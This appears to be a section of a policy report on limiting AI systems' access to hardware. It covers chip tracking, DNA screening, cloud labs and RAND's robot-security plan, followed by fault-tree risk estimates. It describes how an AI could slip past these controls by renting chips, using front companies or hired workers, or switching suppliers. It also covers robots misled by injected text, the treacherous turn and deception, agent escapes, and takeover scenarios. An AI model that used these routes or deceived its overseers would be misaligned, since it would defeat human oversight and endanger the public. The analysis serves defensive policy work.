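Fabs are the easiest to watch because they are enormous, take years to build, and need equipment that only a few companies make. An AI could not build one secretly by any method that now exists. Consumer chips are the hardest to watch because shops sell them to millions of people who do not want to register a graphics card.

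Location tracking has advanced since Barnett and colleagues graded it. A draft of the Chip Security Act from the US House of Representatives (2025) lists several methods, including on-site audits and "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia now requires some cloud firms outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Such software is easier to introduce than new hardware but probably also easier to fool.

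The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking for advanced chips that go abroad. Eastland reports that in early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. None of the three was law yet.

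Smuggling cases give some idea of how much the existing checks miss. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped to provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. If a company that size can trade for so long under suspicion, small purchases by an AI's front company are unlikely to attract attention.

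Location tracking wouldn't detect an AI that rents chips, because the chips stay in the approved data centre and answer every ping from there. Tracking could detect an AI that persuaded somebody to move chips to a hidden building, but an AI that can use a cloud account is less likely to try that.

In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. His plan would ban training above a certain amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the fab. He considers training much easier to control than use, because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The plan would therefore let people keep using existing models. It aims to stop human developers from making a catastrophically dangerous model.

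Barnett's plan would therefore restrain an AI buyer only indirectly. It would make a more capable successor harder to train and keep most chips where officials could find them and switch them off, but it would do little about an existing model that rented a few chips. He also wants governments to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promote cloud access instead, which might even help such a model by expanding the market that a software-only system can use most easily. The recommendation still seems sensible because it keeps the hardware together, and a cloud firm can cut off a rented chip in seconds, whereas police would first have to find a privately held one.

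Stopping an AI before it spreads would be far better. Barnett cites another RAND report that considered stopping an AI that had copied itself widely by shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even those measures might fail.

Fabs check their customers only to a limited extent. US export rules treat an advanced processor from an unapproved designer as a data-centre chip, subject to export controls, unless the fab can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule gives fabs and packaging firms fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The fab has to know which company sent the design, but not whether a person or an AI drew it. A chip that an AI designed for an approved American company passes these checks,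 so they don't enforce the building ban.

### DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories

Many DNA suppliers inspect both the customer and the product, which is unusual. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. A supplier sees the sequence, the account and the delivery address.

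Governments have mostly relied on guidance and funding conditions. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace that framework and enforce it more strictly, again through federal funding. These conditions don't bind private companies that take no federal research grants. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

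Screening fails when a supplier doesn't do it or does it badly. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. Some suppliers have improved their methods since. But customers can try another supplier if one refuses them, so the supplier with the weakest screening largely determines how well the system works.

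Even perfect screening of DNA sequences would miss some dangers. A supplier can recognise a known virus, but the molecules in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario would be new and might not resemble anything on the supplier's list of dangerous sequences. Checking the customer matters more than checking the DNA in that scenario. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they can make these without ordering from a supplier.

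Cloud laboratories have even fewer rules of their own. The general laws on dangerous pathogens and chemicals apply to them, but these laws cover what a laboratory handles and don't require it to find out whether an AI is giving the instructions. The staff can see the whole procedure, the materials and the results, so they can learn more about a customer's work than a DNA supplier can, particularly during a long research programme. A customer who runs thousands of experiments towards an unexplained goal ought to stand out, unless the work looks like ordinary drug research or the customer spreads it over several laboratories.

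A cloud laboratory could require a named scientist to approve each project and sign for anything that leaves the building. This would add little to the cost of a project as large as the one GPT-5 ran at Ginkgo. It would stop an AI that had no human helper, but not one that had hired a qualified scientist.

### Circuit boards, machined parts and 3D printing

Ordinary manufacturers mostly check that they can make what was ordered and that the payment clears. Export controls forbid them to make certain military items for foreign customers, and some manufacturers refuse to make gun parts. They have little reason to question an order for a sensor or a gearbox.

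| Manufacturer | What it can see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board assembler | The layout and the list of parts | The program that the customer installs later |
| Machine shop | The shape, the material and the required precision | The machine that the part belongs to |
| 3D-printing service | The shape of each piece | How the pieces fit together |
| The owner of a 3D printer | Everything, if the owner looks | Nothing, but no outsider sees the job |

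Lawmakers in several US states have proposed requiring 3D printers to detect and block designs for guns. If this works, it will be because guns have a few distinctive parts. A similar check would be harder to apply to robot arms, because their brackets, motors and bearings are also used in printers, bicycles and washing machines.

Since the products are harmless, sellers would have to check the customer. A circuit-board factory could phone a named person before making anything for a new account. If the call took ten minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, it would add $5 to the farmer's $85 order. That cost is noticeable in a business that competes on price, so a factory that skipped the call would win customers from one that made it. The call might still deter a weak agent, but a persistent one could look for a factory that didn't call, much as Mythos 5 looked for another email provider.

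### Whether an AI can own what it buys

The simplest legal barrier to an AI acquiring hardware may be that it isn't a legal person and so can't own property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would explicitly bar AI from owning property.

These laws wouldn't stop an AI from buying through a person or company. If a farmer's AI agent orders a circuit board, the farmer owns the board and owes the money. Most US states already let a company's software make a contract that nobody at the company knows about. The AI can then use the goods without owning them. The same is true if a hired worker buys a robot and lets the AI control it.

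A company can do much to hide who controls it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law might let somebody set up a company, put an AI in control through its operating agreement, and then leave the company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this, but an AI wouldn't need a company without humans, because one with a paid or careless human director would be enough.

Even after an AI has acquired equipment, ownership laws let a court seize the equipment if it has no lawful owner, and they make clear that a human owner is responsible for what the equipment does. That responsibility gives people a reason not to lend their names to an AI, but only if they expect to be caught.

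*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the opposite approach, giving AI agents a legal identity that sellers can check. An agent doing anything economically important would have to register as a special kind of company, an "A-corp", and show its credentials when it made a deal. Businesses would have to verify the credentials and might share liability if they didn't. People shopping online would face no new checks, but agents shopping for them would. A lighter version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

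Registering AI agents would let parts sellers refuse those that had no permission to buy hardware. But without a reliable way to prove that a customer is human, honest companies would register their agents while a rogue agent would pose as a person. Registration is probably more useful for preventing accidents than for stopping an AI that is trying to deceive.

### RAND's plan for robots

Sellers can refuse a customer only until they deliver the machine. After that, safety depends on whether the machine accepts commands from the wrong controller. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) develops RAND's warning that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Many robots share the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them. The attacker might be a criminal, a terrorist group, a state or a misaligned AI.

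The RAND team's worst example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked robots, vehicles and drones bomb fuel tanks while other vehicles block the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container capacity. The team adds that there might be too few trained people to repair the damage if robots had already taken over most repair work. People would then depend on the machines, which is the reverse of the dependence argument.

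They arrange the remedies in a pyramid. The bottom layer is *safe design*. A robot that malfunctions should go somewhere it can wait without harming anyone, and people should monitor the dangerous stages of its work. The middle layer is *security* against physical tampering and hacking. The top layer is *law and regulation*, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous uses or combinations of features. Manufacturers do most of the work in the lower two layers, and law and regulation give them a reason to do it.

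Several of their sample policies resemble the operating ban. One would keep artificial general intelligence out of mobile robots' control systems and allow only narrow AI that can navigate and do a particular job. Another would forbid a general AI from writing or downloading a robot's control program without direct human authorisation and supervision. Together, these policies come close to the wider reading of "control", which includes programming a robot in advance. They are weaker than a full operating ban because a narrow AI could still drive the robot, and a general AI could help make that narrow AI.

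Under other policies, robots would receive updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station, and would ignore wireless signals except from approved sources. This would slow an attack that could now reach a whole fleet by radio. It wouldn't stop a malicious update that the manufacturer had approved by mistake, because the charging stations would deliver that too.

The RAND team also wants robots to have a secure wireless channel for human control, a receiver for keep-out signals and a way to shut down remotely. These would help in an emergency, but each gives an attacker another connection to try. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded Convergent Robotics, a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, write that a permanent connection makes a fleet easier to hack and harder to keep private, but that shutting down a fleet without one could mean visiting warehouses,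 hospitals and people's homes. A connection that can only trigger an emergency stop might be a reasonable compromise.

Documented flaws suggest that the middle layer of the pyramid is currently weak. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and used them to shout abuse at the owners. In 2025, security researchers published a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids, that let a nearby attacker take full control. The attack could then spread from one robot to the next. AI adds a new weakness because a robot can treat text in its surroundings as a command. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which text on posters and bags misled real robots.

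Alt and colleagues explain that current safety standards are mainly about collisions, so a robot can meet them and still obey a hacker. They also say that the EU's AI Act treats most advanced uses of physical AI as high-risk, but that nobody has good technical ways to meet its monitoring and security requirements. The main duties of a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, are due to apply from December 2027 and will require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws.

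#### Specialised robots and banned combinations

The RAND team prefers specialised robots to general ones, arguing that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They borrow a rule from computer security called *least functionality*, under which a machine should have only the features that its job requires. A vacuum cleaner needs no arms, and an elder-care robot may need only a weak grip. A robot without enough onboard computing to run a large model is also less useful to a hostile AI.

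Building specialised robots instead of humanoids is good advice against hijacking, and companies may give up less than it seems by following it, since Lee expects them to prefer specialised machines anyway. But it offers much less protection against self-sufficient AI. A chip factory is already full of machines that do one job each, and enough specialised robots could run a mine or a power station without any humanoids. The risk of self-sufficient AI depends more on how many jobs still need people than on what any single robot can do.

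The RAND team would ban the production and sale, for civilian use, of weaponised robots that combine general abilities with a general AI. They would also consider banning operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials with no people involved, unless the benefits justified the risk. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run a general AI. They suggest regulating these robots carefully or banning them in some sensitive places, but not banning them everywhere.

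They stop there because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable. They find that "few—if any" comprehensive restrictions on combinations of abilities would leave economic competitiveness unharmed. They also expect a ban to be hard to enforce, because a manufacturer could follow its wording while defeating its purpose, a malicious one could ignore it, and inspectors would struggle to keep up with millions of robots. They think existing practices could deal with the risks from most robots if properly applied.

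Their finding makes a universal operating ban look unrealistic, at least for now. It doesn't count against narrower rules for weapons, hazardous materials or military sites, where the burden is small compared with the possible damage. The team argues that such rules should come soon, because changing a design costs much less before the robots are in use.

### Competition between firms and states

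Suppose two companies make the same gearbox. If one halves its labour costs by letting an AI run its factory, the other must do the same or lose its customers, even if both would prefer that neither did. A law that binds both companies can solve this problem within one country.

A national rule can't bind a factory abroad. Writing about AI development in general, Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint needs an agreement that each side can verify. Alt and colleagues expect international competition to bring unsafe robots into use long before anyone has made them safe. The same tension appears in the RAND paper, which recommends that the US government consider restricting dangerous robots, but also that it protect the American robot industry and counter China's attempts to dominate the market.

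An agreement about robots would be harder to check than one about chips. Data centres are visible by satellite, and their electricity use roughly indicates how many chips they hold. An inspector in a robot factory can count the arms but can't tell by looking whether a narrow program or a general AI controls them, and the owner could change the software an hour after the visit. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because a software change can't turn a missile into a different weapon.

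One reply is that an agreement needn't include every company, because a few suppliers control the most important parts. Barnett notes that a small number of fabs make virtually all advanced AI chips, and that only a handful of companies supply their lithography machines and high-speed memory. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a few governments could limit the supply of AI chips for a long time if they agreed. The Match Act reflects this need for agreement, since its current text directs American officials to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan before imposing controls on their companies.

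Agreement can also weaken within a single government. The US government restricted chip sales to China for years. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. By November, the department was tightening its rules again. A restriction that has to last for decades would need more stable support.

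Robot parts give governments less control than chips do. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, have long been leading suppliers of the precision gears in robot joints, and restricting sales of those gears would hurt many robot makers at first. But Chinese manufacturers already compete with them, and the gears are much easier to make than chips. A restriction might delay rivals by a few years while they built their own factories. It would also affect human-controlled robots as much as AI-controlled ones, because a gear maker can't tell which kind it is supplying.

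The rivalry between the United States and China has produced some of the necessary checks. The US government introduced ownership checks to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and Congress may soon require chip tracking for the same purpose. The ownership records could also help investigators find out who is behind a suspicious account. To catch an AI buyer, governments would have to extend the checks to small customers in friendly countries, whom sellers have the least reason to question, and make sellers confirm that a person is responsible for each order.

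## Estimating how much the restriction reduces risk

Nobody has measured how much risk a hardware restriction removes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on how best to model the risks of advanced AI, and few methods for assigning a probability to a catastrophic scenario or comparing it with others. Any figure is therefore a judgement, but working one out is still useful because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows which ones change the answer.

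Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, since there had been too few reactor disasters to estimate their probability from past cases. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study broke possible disasters into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined the results. It used two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. An *event tree* starts from a single event, such as a loss of coolant, and works forward through what could happen next.

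Jackson and colleagues warn that these methods fit AI less well. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI in an open-ended world may fail in a way that nobody has listed. A fault tree that omits a failure leaves out its risk, however careful the estimates for the other branches are.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

At the top of Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in all respects. The AI reaches that level by repeatedly improving itself, which they call *takeoff*. The catastrophe happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

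- a superintelligence can arise through takeoff;
- people build an AI that could start the process;
- containment fails, so that the AI gains enough power to dominate the world;
- people fail to give the AI safe goals;
- the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

A hardware restriction mainly affects containment. It might also affect deterrence, because an AI that still needs human workers has a reason not to kill them. It seems possible to deter even an AI that already dominates the world if people still run its power stations, although Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nothing could deter such an AI.

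Containment has two parts in the tree: limits on takeoff, and measures that hold a superintelligence once it exists. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if one "or" the other fails, but then explain that the AI wins if it takes off "and" nobody contains the result. The second reading makes more sense, because a contained superintelligence doesn't dominate anything. That reading also gives a hardware restriction two chances to work, first by denying the AI better equipment during takeoff and then by keeping the finished superintelligence away from machines.

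Takeoff can happen if the AI runs on more hardware, develops faster hardware or writes better software. Any one of these is enough, so how much blocking the two hardware routes reduces the risk depends on how likely the software route is to work. Suppose each route has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and blocking both hardware routes lowers it to 30%. But if the software route has an 80% chance and the hardware routes stay at 30% each, blocking them only lowers the total from about 90% to 80%.

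Barrett and Baum left their tree without probabilities because they thought the values too uncertain. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, later added some to show how the method works. They based them on a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is more optimistic about giving AI good values. They set three of the six probabilities to 1 for convenience and multiplied the others:

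| Condition | Following Bostrom | Following Goertzel | Their own weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If a hardware restriction lowered Baum and colleagues' figure for containment failure from 0.51 to 0.41, their estimated chance of catastrophe would fall from about 25% to 20%. They stress that they made their estimates with little effort and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They suspect 25% is too high, partly because people may never build an AI that can start the process.

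### What an agent loses when it loses an option

A fault tree shows where a restriction acts, but not what the AI does in response. Sienicki and Sienicki state a simple result that helps with this. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent, let Π₂ be a larger set that includes all of them, and let V(π) be the value the agent can expect from plan π, judged by its own goals. Then

best V(π) in Π₂ ≥ best V(π) in Π₁

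Extra options cannot lower the best outcome the agent can attain. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) proves a similar result, explaining that the agent can ignore any option it doesn't want.

Removing options cannot raise an AI's best attainable result, but it may leave it unchanged. Suppose an AI wants to build a secret workshop and has a 30% chance of success using either its own robots or hired workers. Taking away the robots leaves its best chance at 30%. If hired workers gave it only a 10% chance, taking away the robots would cut its best chance from 30% to 10%. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how good the AI's next-best option is, and even a very effective ban on robots may not reduce the risk at all.

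The result holds only if the agent's goals and surroundings stay the same and the remaining options keep their value. A restriction can break the last condition. If people watch hired workers less closely because they trust the ban on robots, hiring becomes more valuable to the AI.

The result also concerns only the best available plan, which a real AI may not find. An agent that plans poorly might even do better with fewer options to confuse it. The result measures success by the agent's goals, not by harm to people. An agent that can't rent a server might take over a hospital's computers instead. This would serve the agent's goals less well but do much more harm to patients.

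### A formula for the share of risk removed

Three quantities give a rough estimate of the share of risk that a restriction removes:

share removed = c × e × (1 − s)

Here *c* is the share of the risk that involves hardware the AI itself operates, builds or acquires, and *e* is the chance that the restriction holds in those cases. The chance of substitution, *s*, is the chance that the AI reaches the same end by another route when the restriction holds.

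If c is 0.4, the AI uses its own hardware in 40 of every 100 equally bad disasters that would happen without a restriction. If e is 0.8, the restriction holds in 32 of those 40. If s is 0.5, the AI causes the disaster another way in 16 of the 32, so the restriction prevents the other 16, or 16% of the total. For extinction, c may be as high as 0.9, because killing everyone takes so much physical work. With the same e and s, the restriction removes 36% of the risk.

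These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes a good deal when they do:

| Change to the first example | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|
| None (c = 0.4, e = 0.8, s = 0.5) | 16% |
| c falls to 0.2 | 8% |
| c rises to 0.9 | 36% |
| e falls to 0.4 | 8% |
| e rises to 1 | 20% |
| s falls to 0.1 | 29% |
| s rises to 0.9 | 3% |

Perfect enforcement raises the share of risk removed only from 16% to 20%, so someone who starts from these inputs should put more effort into blocking other routes than into perfecting the ban. The share removed can never exceed c, however good the restriction is.

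Sienicki and Sienicki warn against routinely multiplying risk factors, because a single zero makes the estimated risk zero even when the harm could happen without that factor. The formula avoids this because it multiplies only within the cases that the restriction could affect. For the same reason, the three quantities don't have to be independent, but e has to apply to the cases that c covers, and s to the cases in which the restriction holds.

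A more serious problem is that e and s may both get worse as AI becomes more capable. An AI that is better at deceiving people is more likely to get a forbidden order past a seller, which lowers e. It is also better at persuading a worker to do the job instead, which raises s. If e falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of risk removed drops from 16% to about 3%. This isn't inevitable, because defenders will have better AI too, but an estimate based on today's systems probably overstates how much risk the restriction will remove.

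The estimate also depends on which systems pose most of the risk. Suppose moderately capable systems account for a fifth of the risk, with e at 0.9 and s at 0.3, and very capable systems account for the rest, with e at 0.3 and s at 0.9. If c is 0.4 for both, the restriction removes about 25% of the risk from moderately capable systems but only about 1% of the risk from very capable ones, or 6% overall. Averaging e and s first, weighted by each group's share of the risk, and then multiplying would give less than 4%, so it is better to calculate the two cases separately.

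Most of these inputs have to come from expert opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. An expert who estimated e shortly after AI agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 might well set it too low, while estimates from the year before might have been too high.

### Delay

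A restriction that eventually fails may still give people time to notice and correct a dangerous system. If they have a 20% chance of doing so each year, three extra years give them about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³).

This calculation assumes that the system already exists and that people can examine it. It also assumes that the yearly chance of a correction stays at 20% whatever happened in earlier years, that a correction is permanent, and that the system does nothing disastrous in the meantime. The chance of a correction within three years would be about 14% if the yearly chance were 5%, and about 78% if it were 40%.

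A constant chance is probably the least realistic assumption. Some dangerous systems may be easy to recognise, while others hide their goals well. Suppose half of the systems each have a 40% chance per year of being caught, and the other half have no chance. The average chance in the first year is still 20%, but the average over three years is now 39%, and it never exceeds 50% however long people have.

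Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether an AI with bad values would reveal itself while it is still weak. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, then strikes. Goertzel expects such an AI to give itself away before it learns to deceive people, because a web of lies is difficult to keep up. Baum and colleagues, who call this the "sordid stumble", found it much more plausible and gave it a weight of 0.9. A delay is very useful if Goertzel is right, because the AI will probably make a revealing mistake. But if Bostrom is right, people may spend the extra years becoming more confident in an AI that is waiting until it is strong enough to strike.

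The weight of 0.9 now looks too high. In 2017, Baum and colleagues could point out that AI was far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Uuk and colleagues have since reviewed several demonstrations of models deceiving people strategically, including some that pretended to share their trainers' aims. They rate the evidence only "weakly plausible", partly because the tests were artificial and it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal. Even so, a 20% yearly chance of catching a skilled deceiver is no longer a safe assumption.

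Delay can also increase the risk if AI software keeps improving and people keep buying computers and robots for themselves while the restriction is in place. When the restriction fails or a government lifts it, a much more capable AI can use a much larger stock of machines, and a change that people could have watched and corrected as it unfolded happens suddenly. Barrett and Baum include a version of this in their tree, in which an AI takes off rapidly because plenty of hardware is already available.

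An operating ban limits this build-up better than the other two bans because it gives companies less reason to buy robots. Even so, the delay is most useful if people spend it finding dangerous systems and securing the machines they already have, and it may be harmful if they just wait.

The earlier estimate can also include the benefit of delay. In the first example, the AI found another route in 16 of the 100 disasters. If that route always took three years longer, people would catch about 8 of the 16, and the total removed would rise from 16% to about 24%. The extra 8 points depend on all the assumptions above, so it is better to report those points separately.

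### Four outcomes

The same restriction can be nearly useless against one kind of disaster and valuable against another. The inputs below are again illustrative.

| Outcome | c | e | s | Share removed | Best-supported input | Mostly guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber damage | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25% | c | e |
| Mass-casualty attack with human help | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2% | s | c |
| Lasting loss of control | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16% | e | c and s |
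| Extinction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% | c | s, and e after a takeover |

For cyber damage, the low value of c is well supported, because AI models have already taken over whole test networks without any machines of their own. The chance that an acquisition ban would hold against an AI that is already breaking into computers is a guess, but it hardly matters because c is so small that the restriction would remove only 5% of the risk even if e were 1 and s were 0.

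Researchers can also estimate the total risk better here than for the other outcomes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks this risk down into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. For example, 100 attackers who each try 10 times a year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause about $20 million of damage a year. A hardware restriction changes this figure only if it makes attacks rarer or less likely to succeed, perhaps by stopping an AI from renting computers to launch more of them.

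**Mass-casualty attack with human help.** People do the physical work in this case, so c covers only attacks that also need equipment under the AI's control, such as a cloud laboratory or a fleet of drones. Nobody knows what share of plots that would be. The evidence on substitution is somewhat better, because people have long made weapons without robots. The Hong trial of AI help in the laboratory suggests that beginners are a poor substitute for automated equipment, but skilled helpers would be a much better one. The value of s is therefore set high here, and it might need to be higher still for a group that already has an experienced biologist.

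**Lasting loss of control.** The escapes of 2026 are direct evidence about e because they show how barriers around AI agents fail in practice. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, but they suggest that 0.8 is optimistic. If e is 0.4, the share of risk removed falls from 16% to 8%.

The values of c and s are mostly guesswork. Uuk and colleagues judged that none of the 19 studies in their review gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the test. They add that researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For instance, researchers can't responsibly let an AI try to gain power in order to measure how well it substitutes one route for another.

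Their review also leaves out the case where people gradually hand decisions over to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could become permanent without any single disaster. People might stay numerous and prosperous but lose the institutions and skills needed to take decisions back. Most of this handover could happen in offices, where a hardware restriction has no effect. An operating ban might still help a little, because the people who run the mines and power stations would keep some bargaining power.

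**Extinction.** The high value of c has the best support, because two of the four capabilities that RAND considers necessary for extinction are physical. Substitution is harder to judge. Hired workers can build a weapon, but they can't maintain the AI's computers after everyone is dead, so s may be well below 0.5. If s is 0.2, the share removed rises from 36% to 58%. But an AI that could design self-copying biological machines might hardly need ordinary hardware. If that makes s 0.9, the share falls to 7%.

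The value of e may be too high, because an AI that had already taken control of governments and companies could lift the restriction. Suppose half of the extinction risk comes after such a takeover, and e is only 0.1 for that half and 0.8 for the other. The average is then 0.45, and the share of risk removed falls from 36% to about 20%. A restriction meant to prevent extinction therefore depends heavily on other measures that prevent loss of control.

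A restriction could also reduce the risk of extinction without preventing the first disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe, p, from Q, the chance that people then avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The risk that a catastrophe happens and one of these outcomes follows is

p × (1 − Q)

If p is 10% and Q is 0.7, this risk is 3%. Suppose a hardware restriction leaves p unchanged but raises Q to 0.85, because the AI has no machines to pursue survivors or keep itself running. The risk then falls by half, to 1.5%, even though a catastrophe is just as likely. This may be the best way to think about how the restriction reduces extinction risk. The formula leaves out permanent outcomes that can happen without a catastrophe, such as the gradual handover of decisions to AI.

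### What the restriction costs

Whether a restriction is worth having depends on the size of the original risk as well as the share removed. Removing 16% of a 10% risk lowers it by 1.6 percentage points, which would justify a very large sacrifice if the outcome is extinction, while removing 16% of a 0.01% risk lowers it by 0.0016 points. People who disagree about the size of the danger can therefore agree on every input in the formula and still disagree about the restriction.

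The restriction also makes people give up benefits, such as AI-run laboratory work and faster chip design. If AI-run laboratories would have found a treatment three years sooner, the restriction's harms include the deaths of people waiting for it. These losses are easier to predict than the disasters the restriction might prevent, but nobody has added them up.

A limit doesn't have to remove most of the benefit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a mathematical model of an agent that pursues an imperfect measure of what people want. In the model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the measure is extraordinarily detailed, but an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the present situation. This supports looking for a partial restriction, such as letting AI run a single well-understood instrument while keeping it out of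 chip factories. However, the result concerns limits on capability in general and doesn't establish where a limit on hardware should lie.

Isolation can also make an AI's goals worse. Baum and colleagues point out that strong confinement makes containment more likely to succeed but may keep an AI from learning what people value, because it observes them less. In their example, lowering the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.41 through confinement has no net benefit if the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals rises from 0.55 to about 0.68. This is less of a problem for a hardware restriction than for full isolation, because the AI can still read and talk to people.

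False confidence could be the most serious of these drawbacks. If a restriction removes 16% of the risk, 84% remains. If governments and companies then relax their other safeguards enough to raise the remaining risk by 19%, the total returns to its original level. For an outcome where the restriction removes only 2% of the risk, a rise of about 2% cancels the benefit. A company that announces that its AI "can't touch the physical world" may be right about robots, but the announcement could still make customers less careful about their passwords, their laboratories and the people their AI can hire.
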